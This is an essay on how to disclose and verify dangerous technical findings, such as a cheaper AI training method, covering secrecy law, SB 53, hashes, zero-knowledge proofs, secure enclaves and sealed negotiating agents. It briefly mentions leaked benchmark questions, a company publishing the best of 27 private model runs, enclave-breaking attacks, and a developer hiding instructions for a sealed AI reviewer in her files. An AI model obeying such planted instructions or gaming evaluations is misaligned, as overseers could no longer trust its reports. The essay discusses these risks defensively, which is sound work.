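The owner of an idea may sell it cheaply or give it away, and nobody else has much reason to complain unless an employer or co-inventor owns part of it. But a developer who gives away a method that helps someone build a weapon gives up only her own claim to it. The people the weapon might hurt have not agreed to the risk, and she has no authority to agree for them.

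She couldn't compensate them either. If a company steals a method worth $5 million, a court can order it to pay her $5 million, which leaves her about as well off as if it had bought the method. But if she sells the method for $5 million and the sale has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10 million, twice what she earned. If the disaster happened, her whole fee would cover 1/20,000 of the damage.

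But the rule that nobody can consent for others would forbid too much if taken literally. Authors publish chemistry textbooks without asking permission from everyone who could be harmed if a reader misused them. Silence also imposes risks on other people. If HAWK's designers had persuaded Anthropic to hide its attack, companies might have adopted a signature scheme weaker than it looked. The designers owned their work, but they couldn't accept that risk for everyone who would have relied on the scheme.

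The public also benefited from learning that DNA screening had missed redesigned proteins, even though Microsoft's researchers withheld the most sensitive data. So the discoverer's permission or refusal isn't enough to decide whether a dangerous result should be released. Someone has to weigh the benefits against the harm, preferably someone accountable to the people at risk.

The chance that somebody else will find the same method also gives a developer who relies on a trade secret a reason to sell quickly. For a developer who is worried about harm, it is a reason to warn people quickly, because once a second person has found the method, a third is more likely to find it too.

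An owner can keep a trade secret forever without explaining why. Secrecy for safety is justified only while the reason for it still holds, but unlike a patent, it has no set time limit. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, will be just as dangerous in 20 years.

The best person to tell first about a dangerous capability may be unlikely to pay for the information. A regulator won't buy the training method, and a firm that rents out chips may not welcome news that customers could soon need fewer of them. In code-breaking, the US government may decide whom developers must tell first. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant AI finding.

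### Why patents and NDAs misfire

A patent has to teach skilled readers to copy the invention, so someone who patented a dangerous method would be publishing instructions for misuse. Keller (2026) argues in *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* that the audience for patents has changed, and calls the filings the world's largest open-source intelligence database.

The developer would get a right to sue in return. She could use it to license her method only to careful companies, but a criminal group wouldn't ask for a licence, and the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter a hostile government.

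An NDA keeps the description private, but it protects the person who reveals the information, who may not be the one in danger. Suppose a safety organisation signs the developer's NDA, reads her method and concludes that it would let small groups train dangerous models. The organisation can't warn regulators unless the developer releases it from the NDA, and she may be about to sell the method to a company that wants no publicity.

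US trade secret law protects people who report a suspected crime to officials in confidence. That may not help the organisation, because making training cheaper is not a crime. A better NDA would specify whom the organisation may warn and what it may tell them. For example, it could let the organisation give a regulator the size of the saving and the evidence for it, but not the method. A developer who feared harm would have little reason to object.

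### Szilard's secret patent

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to use a patent to control a danger. He was living in London in 1933 when he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases particles that set off another. He applied for a British patent in June 1934 and asked for it to be kept secret. The patent office accepted it in 1936 but didn't publish it until 1949. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, held the secrecy order.

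Szilard didn't want to make money from his nuclear patents. In 1936 he wrote to the Cambridge physicists Ernest Rutherford and John Cockcroft that he didn't regard them as his property. He thought scientists with no financial interest should decide what to do with them, and suggested several leading physicists for this role, including Enrico Fermi. If a dangerous industry grew out of the research, the patents might give those scientists some influence over it. If nobody could find a disinterested way to manage the patents, he preferred to withdraw them.

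Szilard understood that owning an idea and deciding whether to spread it are separate matters, and he tried to hand both to people he trusted. But a British patent applied only in Britain, and secrecy couldn't stop physicists elsewhere from doing the same experiments. In early 1939, groups in Paris and New York both found that uranium releases extra neutrons when it splits, which a chain reaction needs. Szilard, by then in New York, urged the Paris group to keep the result secret, but it published.

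Szilard's patent revealed very little of use. Nobody discovered nuclear fission until the end of 1938, so he didn't know which material would work. His design relied on heavy forms of the neutron that nobody had shown to exist, and he removed a passage about uranium and thorium that came closer to the truth. The design would not have produced a bomb, and probably not a working reactor. One historian of nuclear secrecy thinks it was reasonable to dismiss Szilard as something of a crank before 1939, though another Szilard expert gives the patents much more credit.

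A safety organisation that receives a worrying letter from an unknown developer can't tell from the letter alone whether the danger is real. Szilard's readers in 1935 had the same problem with his document, because he was right about the danger but wrong about most of the physics.

### The Invention Secrecy Act

In the United States, the government can impose the kind of secrecy that Szilard could only ask for. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, patent office staff screen applications and send any whose publication might harm national security to a defence or other agency. If the head of that agency thinks it would, the patent office must issue a secrecy order, according to the Federal Register (2025). While the order lasts, the office won't grant the patent or publish the application.

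Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, explains what this means for a private inventor. The inventor, and anyone else who knows about the invention, must not disclose any information about it. Those who do risk a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. The government has to renew each order every year in peacetime, but it rarely cancels one:

| US fiscal year | Orders in effect at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders cancelled |
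|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 43 | 77 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 6 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 27 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 40 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 18 | 30 |

The 2018 figures come from the Federation of American Scientists, and those for 2022 to 2024 come from its *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office data. The 2025 totals come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, and the number for private inventors comes from *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent practice. These two sources are weaker, but they agree on the total, which matches the previous year's figure plus new orders minus cancelled ones.

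In 2025 the government cancelled fewer than 1 in 200 of the orders in force. Some of the rest surely cover real military secrets, since most orders apply to work by the government or its contractors. But outsiders can't tell how many are no longer needed.

Inventors can't easily predict whether the Act will affect them, because the government keeps the list of technologies that trigger a review secret. The most recent version the public can read, from 1971, included chemical weapons but also solar generators and inflatable boats. An inventor may ask for compensation, though Nestor quotes a 1980 congressional report that called this right "more illusory than real".

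The Act also misses methods that their owners keep as trade secrets or post on forums, because officials screen only patent applications. This gap matters more for AI than for warheads. US law lets inventors publish first and apply for a patent up to a year later, so a secrecy order might forbid a developer to discuss a method that thousands of people had already read online. Nestor would narrow this grace period for inventions under secrecy orders, and give inventors more warning about which inventions could receive one.

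She also thinks the orders may violate the constitutional right to free speech, because they stop people before they speak instead of punishing them afterwards. Few inventors get a court to consider this, because much of the evidence is secret and an inventor may no longer have a case if the government cancels the order.

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the US government tried to stop The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing Howard Morland's account of the hydrogen bomb. The case did not involve a patent. Morland had read public material, including an encyclopedia, and interviewed scientists who had worked on nuclear weapons, but he had no access to classified files.

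The government argued that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, wherever the facts came from. Unlike trade secret law, this rule applies even to people who work out a design alone, because it is based on the danger of the information and not on who owns it.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) ordered a magazine not to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping publication would seriously damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights to protect.

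That comparison favours secrecy whenever the imagined disaster is large enough, however unlikely, so it needs an estimate of how much the article would add. The magazine's lawyers told the court that everything in the article was already public, according to Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). This didn't fully answer the judge, because bringing scattered facts together can save a weapons designer a lot of work. But the government's case weakened as more of the supposed secrets were found in published sources, and the attempt to ban the article had suggested that Morland was at least partly right.

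In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. The United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the ban was lawful, but Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, notes that judges still use Warren's opinion as a precedent.

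Both sides said they were acting for the public, so neither could settle the dispute by showing that it owned the information.

### A method that is both valuable and dangerous

The developer's training method falls under both sets of rules, so she has to decide which to apply first. It makes sense to start with the safety rules, because she can't take back a publication, and a month's delay would still leave her able to sell the method as a secret.

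A provisional patent application would record the date of her claim without publishing anything, and give her a year to decide whether to continue. But officials also screen these applications, and if they imposed a secrecy order, she couldn't tell the safety organisation about her method without permission. This is unlikely, as private inventors received only 18 new orders in 2025.

Selling a method to one company may satisfy the rules for intellectual property but not those for dangerous capabilities. The buyer would want to keep the method from everyone else, but would also want to use it on the largest models it could train, which may be the main danger.

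The sale could also weaken regulation. SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that would have needed 5 × 10²⁶ operations could use her method to train an equally capable model with 5 × 10²⁵. If it had no larger models, the law wouldn't apply to it. The EU's rules would still cover the model, because the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a serious risk. If the company called the method a trade secret, California might not realise that models this capable could now fall below its threshold.

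She could therefore sell the method on the condition that she may tell regulators how large the saving is. That might lower the price, because rivals could learn from a leak that such a saving exists. If she decided that nobody should have the method, she would give up the whole price to protect strangers. There is a good argument for paying her something in that case, as the Invention Secrecy Act promises, but whoever paid her would first need strong evidence that the method works.

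### A test made of dangerous questions

Suppose an evaluator writes 500 questions to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An expert spends four hours on each question and its answer, at $100 an hour, so the set costs $200,000. The evaluator may want to keep the set secret because it cost money, because companies could train their models on the questions, or because the answers are dangerous.

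The evaluator can waive the intellectual property concern by giving the question set away. If the questions leak and models learn them, it can pay another $200,000 for a new set, but it can't make the leaked answers secret again. Anyone who trusted scores from the old set after the leak may also have been misled.

Test questions can be hazardous even without the answers, because a good test concentrates on the steps that people find hardest. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International*, recommends that government institutes share general evaluation standards freely with their counterparts abroad but decide case by case whether to share detailed methods. A leak of those methods could show people how to get dangerous abilities out of a model.

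Thurnherr usefully asks separately whether information is commercially sensitive and whether a leak would be dangerous. But in her scheme, a clear yes to either question means the institute doesn't share the information with the network for now. Her reason is practical, since the institutes depend on companies that might stop cooperating. The two answers should still lead to different next steps. The institute can ask the owner's permission to share a test set that is only commercially sensitive, but that permission isn't enough if a leak would be dangerous.

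The evaluator could publish the test's subjects, number of questions and overall scores, lend the questions to a few other evaluators, and show the answers only to the people who mark the test. It should share the scores for each question only with people who can see the questions, because an attacker could use those scores to learn which steps a model can help with.

### When a company calls safety information a trade secret

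SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025), requires large AI companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A company may remove parts of these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

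Trade secrets and public safety appear in the same list, although they protect different people. Suppose a company's report contained this sentence: "After two weeks of training on our laboratory dataset, the model raised novices' success at growing the virus from 10% to 40%." The company could remove the name of the virus for safety and the details of the dataset to protect its investment. The two percentages wouldn't help anyone grow a virus, and a competitor would learn little from them. They might show attackers which model to try, but they are also what the public most needs to know. A company that hid them would more likely be worried about embarrassment or lawsuits than about safety or competitors.

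Readers of the published version can't check this, because they see only the company's explanation. SB 53 requires the company to keep the full text but doesn't make it send that text to the state. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI handles this better, because companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office their full reports, except for parts that national security law requires them to remove. The companies also publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safety measures. AI Office officials can compare the two versions, and they have a legal duty to protect the trade secrets they read.

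Companies must report critical safety incidents to California officials within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that officials must consider the risk to the company's trade secrets before they pass a report to other parts of government. They don't need the company's permission to share it.

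Martinez points out that SB 53 mentions only a company's own trade secrets, but the company may also have signed NDAs protecting the secrets of suppliers or partners. NDAs usually allow disclosures that the law compels, but some disclosures under SB 53 are optional, so a company that made one might break its contract. The company could argue that other laws require it to remove the partner's information, though it is unclear how much this would let it remove. It could avoid the problem in future contracts by reserving the right to report safety information.

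SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, whatever their contracts say. It doesn't protect an outside reviewer who signed the developer's NDA, which is another reason to include the right to warn in the agreement.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

Who can see the information is a clue to why a company restricts it. A company that shows its test results to investors but not to a regulator is probably protecting its business. Safety is a more believable reason if the company gives the regulator everything but withholds the results from its own sales staff.

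A company that keeps details secret for safety reasons should also give some idea of what would end the secrecy, such as a patch, a new screening tool or publication by somebody else. If it stays silent long after that has happened, it needs another reason.

A company loses nothing by hiding a bad test result, but Anthropic gave up sales when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release. That is also some evidence that its concern was sincere, though the restriction brought the model publicity too.

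The developer probably has both reasons for withholding details. She doesn't have to prove which is stronger if she tells the safety organisation which reason applies to each detail. She might keep her list of failed experiments private because a competitor would pay for it, and let the organisation share it once she has been paid. She might withhold the line of code because it could do harm, and ask the organisation never to pass it on without an outside review, even if she later changes her mind.

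## How can a result be checked without being given away?

An organisation may be able to test the developer's line of code without reading it. How hard that is depends on the kind of result. Anthropic's attack on HAWK was easy to check, because anyone could run the code for a few hours and see whether it recovered the secret key from a weakened version of the scheme. Anthropic also published an attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher, but it needs 2⁸⁹ steps, which is too many for anyone to run. Experts have to judge from the written argument whether the step count is right. A computer-checked proof would show that the reasoning is valid, but an expert would still have to check that the theorem matches the announced claim.

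The developer's claim is closer to the HAWK attack, since anyone with her program could check it by training two models and comparing the cost. But they could also read the program. She can avoid this in several ways, some of which require handing over much more than others.

### A dated fingerprint

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file. The developer could hash a description of her method and send the string to the organisation. If somebody else announced the same method a year later, she could publish her description, and anyone could hash it and compare the result with the string she sent.

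If a method is only one line long, a rival could write a million plausible changes to an optimiser, hash them all in a few seconds and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

The string would prove that she had the file by that date, but not that the method works. She could also cheat by committing to a thousand ideas and later revealing only the one that proved right. A commitment is more useful just before a test, because it stops her from changing the program between runs.

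### A proof that hides the method

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without showing them why. Google used one in March 2026, after its researchers found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) estimates that the attack would need about a twentieth as many physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, as people had thought. Google consulted the US government, published the estimate with a proof, and withheld the circuits, the instructions the quantum computer would follow.

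To make the proof, Google fed each secret circuit into a public checking program. The program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the operations. The proof shows that the program finished without an error but reveals nothing else about the circuit. A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing.

Two weeks later a security firm produced a valid proof of a false result. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the program could fail to count malformed instructions. The firm's fake circuit therefore appeared to use none of the most resource-intensive operations, while Google's best one used 2.1 million. Google has fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. But people who accept such a proof without trusting the physicists still have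 to trust the checking program.

Google's secret lasted about two months. By 1 June a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, had worked out circuits that needed similar resources by reading Google's earlier papers. Craig Gidney, who made the original discovery, had expected something like this. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) argues that announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. An announcement also lets criminals know whom to threaten. He now thinks Google should publish such results. Publishing is easier to defend when an attack needs a quantum computer nobody has built than when anyone could use the method immediately.

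The developer probably couldn't produce a proof like Google's, because proving every step of a program takes far more computation than running it, and a training run has an enormous number of steps. *NDAI Agreements* points out that a proof also covers only the properties somebody thought to ask about. A buyer promised something that lifts 10,000 pounds on very little petrol may expect a forklift and receive an elephant. Similarly, a proof that the developer's method saves computation wouldn't reveal whether it makes models harder to inspect.

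### Tests on questions the developer hasn't seen

The developer could keep her model and run it on new questions written by the reviewer. This would show what the model can do while revealing only its answers. The questions have to be new because existing ones may have leaked. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. It also cites a case in which an AI company privately tried 27 versions of a model on a popular leaderboard and published the best score. If 27 equally good versions differ only by luck, the best will score about two standard deviations above their true level on average. The reviewer should therefore ask for the hash of a single model before sending any questions.

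Even then, the developer could forward the questions to a commercial model and send back its answers. She could also agree to train a model with $100 of computation and secretly spend $1,000 to win a $50,000 grant.

The developer could avoid suspicion of using someone else's model by giving hers to a tester who works for neither side. The tester would run the questions and tell the organisation only the score. Large companies seldom give outsiders this much access. Trask and colleagues report that access to a leading model's weights mostly goes to evaluators with close ties to the company, such as its own employees. The developer's small models are worth much less, so she can share them more easily, though a skilled tester might learn something about her method from the weights.

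The developer could still cheat by hiring several testers and showing the organisation only the best report. If each tester wrongly passes 1% of bad methods, and their mistakes are independent, a bad method sent to five testers has a 4.9% chance of passing at least once. The organisation should therefore choose the tester and receive the report directly.

### Watching the method run

The tester has to supervise the training to check what resources it uses. The developer might cheat by hiding a trained model in her program and pretending to train it from scratch. The tester can prevent this by limiting her program to one megabyte and disconnecting the machine from the internet. A model with 100 million weights takes up about 200 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so it wouldn't fit in the program, and the program couldn't download it. The tester should also tune the standard method personally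 instead of relying on the developer's version.

A tester who watches the program run learns more than one who sees only a score. They can see how fast it runs, how its error falls and how much memory it uses, and a specialist might guess from this what kind of change the developer made. For example, an optimiser that stores an extra number for every weight needs more memory.

The two sides also have to agree on which machine to run the test on. If they use the developer's, she could tamper with the measurements, and if they use the tester's, the tester could copy her code.

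### Sealing the computation

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read its data. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip encrypts the program's memory and signs a hash of the software it is running. The developer and the tester each check this signature, called an attestation, to make sure the machine is running the software they agreed on. Then the developer sends her method and the tester sends the data. The machine releases the result and deletes the rest.

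Both sides would normally want to read all the software first, but the developer's code contains the secret line. In Trask and colleagues' method, each side can black out parts of its code. A separate tool then certifies that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. This should suit the developer, because her secret line is ordinary arithmetic and the tester could read everything around it.

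The first trial between two organisations used stand-ins for the secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the British AI Security Institute, under its earlier name, supplied five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. The machine ran for 71 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

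In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial in which outside evaluators tested a model without either side having to reveal its secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that until then, either the evaluator had to hand over the test or the company had to hand over the model. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions from a private safety benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the model with its own questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the responses. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software used in the trial, is also working with NIST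 on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets.

The evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. Some of the model's code relied on proprietary components that AVERI knew it couldn't inspect, and it accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild all the system software to check it, and a Google service verified the attestation, on machines in Google's cloud.

These trials ran models that were already trained, while the developer's test would have to train new ones inside the sealed machine. The Google trial used a single H100 chip, which is enough to train small models. The developer should also limit what the machine releases. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a sealed test that releases only one combined result, which would leave little room for her line of code to leak.

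### Breaking the seal

In 2025 researchers broke the seal with equipment costing less than $1,000. Their attack, TEE.fail, uses a device that fits between a server's memory and its circuit board. The memory is encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker can work out secrets by looking for repeats. The researchers recovered the keys that sign attestations, which let them pass off an unprotected machine as a sealed one.

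Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its protections don't cover such physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that designers should plan for physical attacks. Until they do, the developer and the tester should rent a machine from a large cloud company that has no stake in the result, rather than keep one in either's office. The attacker has to install the device by hand, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that this makes machines in tightly guarded data centres harder to attack.

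Guarding the building doesn't stop attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used such an attack to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips, so the two sides should also check which chip they are renting.

### Agents that negotiate inside the machine

*NDAI Agreements* proposes using sealed machines to sell ideas. A human buyer who turns down an idea still remembers it, but a machine can delete it. The inventor and the buyer therefore each send an AI agent into the machine to negotiate for them.

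In the paper's model, an idea is worth *ω* if the buyer invests in it. The inventor knows this value, while the buyer knows only that it lies between zero and a known maximum. The inventor could earn a fraction *α* of the value without the buyer. Without protection, Arrow's paradox applies, so she shows him nothing and earns *αω*.

Inside the machine, her agent can show his agent the whole idea. His agent has a budget that it can't exceed. The two agents split the gains from the deal equally, which gives this price:

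price = *ω* × (1 + *α*)/2

If both agents accept, the machine sends the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, or time runs out, it deletes the idea and all record of the talks.

Suppose the training method is worth $10 million to a company and the developer could earn $2 million from it on her own. Then *α* is 0.2 and the price is $6 million. The deal leaves both her and the company $4 million better off. *NDAI Agreements* proves that with flawless agents and secure enough hardware, full disclosure and a sale at this price is the only stable outcome.

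Real agents make mistakes, but the budget cap limits the buyer's loss if his agent offers too much, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer below her acceptance threshold. Suppose ideas are worth anything from zero to $10 million and the fair price is 60% of the value, so the buyer sets the cap at $6 million. He can then tolerate errors of up to $6 million either way, whereas without the cap he would lose money on average once his agent's errors could exceed $4 million.

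The acceptance threshold also causes half of the good deals to fail, because offers in the model are as likely to be too low as too high, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer that is even slightly low. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the two safeguards preserve most of the gains. The paper considers having the buyer's agent add a little to every offer, but this is worthwhile only if the inventor's share is below half, and in the main model it is always above half.

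Hardware security also limits how valuable an idea the inventor can safely put into the machine. The paper suggests splitting the secret among five cloud companies, so that three of them would have to conspire to steal it. Each would weigh a third of the value against the business it would lose if caught. The paper assumes a 4.4% chance of detection and a loss of $7.5 billion per company, so theft doesn't pay as long as:

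0.956 × (value ÷ 3) ≤ 0.044 × $7.5 billion

This gives a ceiling of about $1 billion. If an idea were worth more, the inventor would put only part of it into the machine. The paper calls its assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the estimate covers only thieves with a cloud business to lose, which excludes foreign intelligence services. The ceiling also depends on what a thief could earn, so it is no guide to ideas that are worth little money but could do enormous harm.

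### Do the agents trust the seal?

So far, this kind of negotiation has been tested only in simulations. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models each play an inventor's agent and try to sell ten inventions. They told the agents different things about their surroundings, but none was actually running in a sealed machine. Another model scored how much each agent disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

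| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a sealed machine | 0.30 |
| It was in a sealed machine | 0.45 |
| It was in a sealed machine, and a security check passed | 0.47 |
| It was in a sealed machine, but the security check failed | 0.09 |

Every model disclosed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven disclosed more than they had on the claim alone, but three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose disclosure fell by about 71%. The theory predicts full disclosure in a sealed machine, but the agents disclosed less than half on average. In an earlier experiment with the board game Diplomacy, AI players who could negotiate in sealed conditions formed fewer and weaker alliances than players who couldn't.

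This may be easier to fix than it looks, because the developer can check the attestation herself before uploading anything and then order her agent to disclose everything. The agent then doesn't have to judge whether disclosure is safe. The models in the experiment are also older than today's best.

A bigger problem for a developer who fears harm is that a successful deal gives the buyer the idea. She would want the machine to release a verdict and then delete the idea in every case. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argue that a capable model that keeps no memory could act as a trusted third party. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies sealed AI to public grant decisions. A sealed AI reviewer could read the developer's line of code, run experiments and answer the organisation's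 questions. She might cheat by hiding instructions to the reviewer in her files, so the organisation should first test the reviewer on files that contain hidden instructions. Ten yes-or-no answers are too few to spell out a line of code, but they could identify one idea from a list of about a thousand.

### What to leave out of the first message

Each of these checks starts with a message to a stranger. A member of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team has invited people with potentially hazardous findings to get in touch through a short form, anonymously if they like. The team member asks them to leave sensitive details out of the form and offers to arrange a phone call or another more secure channel. Another biosecurity specialist gave similar advice, and thought experts would much rather hear a mistaken worry than have a real danger spread because someone was too nervous to write. This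 specialist also strongly advised against creating hazards in order to study them.

The first person to open a message often can't judge it, and may forward it to several others. Funders can start assessing a proposal from a message that contains no secrets. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, asked for no more than 500 words at the first stage of a 2026 biosecurity call and invited only selected applicants to send more. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has asked applicants for a plain summary without confidential information, and uses the summary to find suitable expert reviewers.

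### A protocol for the training method

The developer's first message could read: "I have changed one part of the training procedure, and it cut computation tenfold on models with up to 100 million weights. I have left out the method because I think it could do harm if it spread. I can run a test on data you choose. Who would read my reply, and where would you keep it?" She could attach a hash of her method. The organisation can decide from the message whether the claim is worth testing, and an employee who forwards it would reveal the size of the saving but not the method.

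The next step is a blind test. The tester chooses data the developer has never seen and three sizes of model, which would cost $100, $1,000 and $10,000 to train with the standard method. If the developer is right, her method costs a tenth as much, so training all three models with both methods costs $12,210 in computation. Before the test starts, the two sides write down what would count as a pass, and the developer sends the hash of her program. They run the test in a sealed machine if they can arrange one. Otherwise the tester watches it on a machine the developer has rented, and the organisation gives the result less weight.

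The trend across model sizes matters as much as the average saving. If the saving falls from tenfold for the smallest model to sevenfold for the next and fourfold for the largest, it may disappear at the next size up. If the method passes, a second tester should repeat the comparison with a separately tuned version of the standard method, so that the two tests don't share a flaw.

No one should read the line until this is done. The organisation proposes three specialists in training methods who neither work for nor own shares in a company that trains models, and the developer picks one as the reviewer. This lets her reject a reviewer she distrusts but not choose a friend. The reviewer signs an agreement that allows them to warn regulators about the size of the saving.

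The reviewer reads the method on the developer's screen and takes no copy. This is weak protection, since anybody can memorise one line, so the tests come first. The reviewer then tells the organisation in writing, without describing the method, whether the saving is likely to continue in much larger models, whether the method would make models easier or harder to inspect, and how soon somebody else would find it.

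**The organisation may still have to refuse at this step.** If the developer won't let even one person, or a sealed AI reviewer, read the line, the organisation will know that the method works but not whether it should help the method spread. It shouldn't then pay for larger training runs or endorse her in public. It could still confirm the test results privately to a regulator, if she agrees.

The organisation may also have to refuse funding after the reviewer has read the method. If the reviewer concludes that the method would mainly help careless groups train dangerous models, a good test result is a reason not to fund more work on it. The organisation should tell the developer this, and could offer to pay her for different research.

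If the answers are favourable, the organisation can fund the next experiments and include money for security. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends that funders of risky life-science research do something similar. The grant agreement should state who may announce the result and when.
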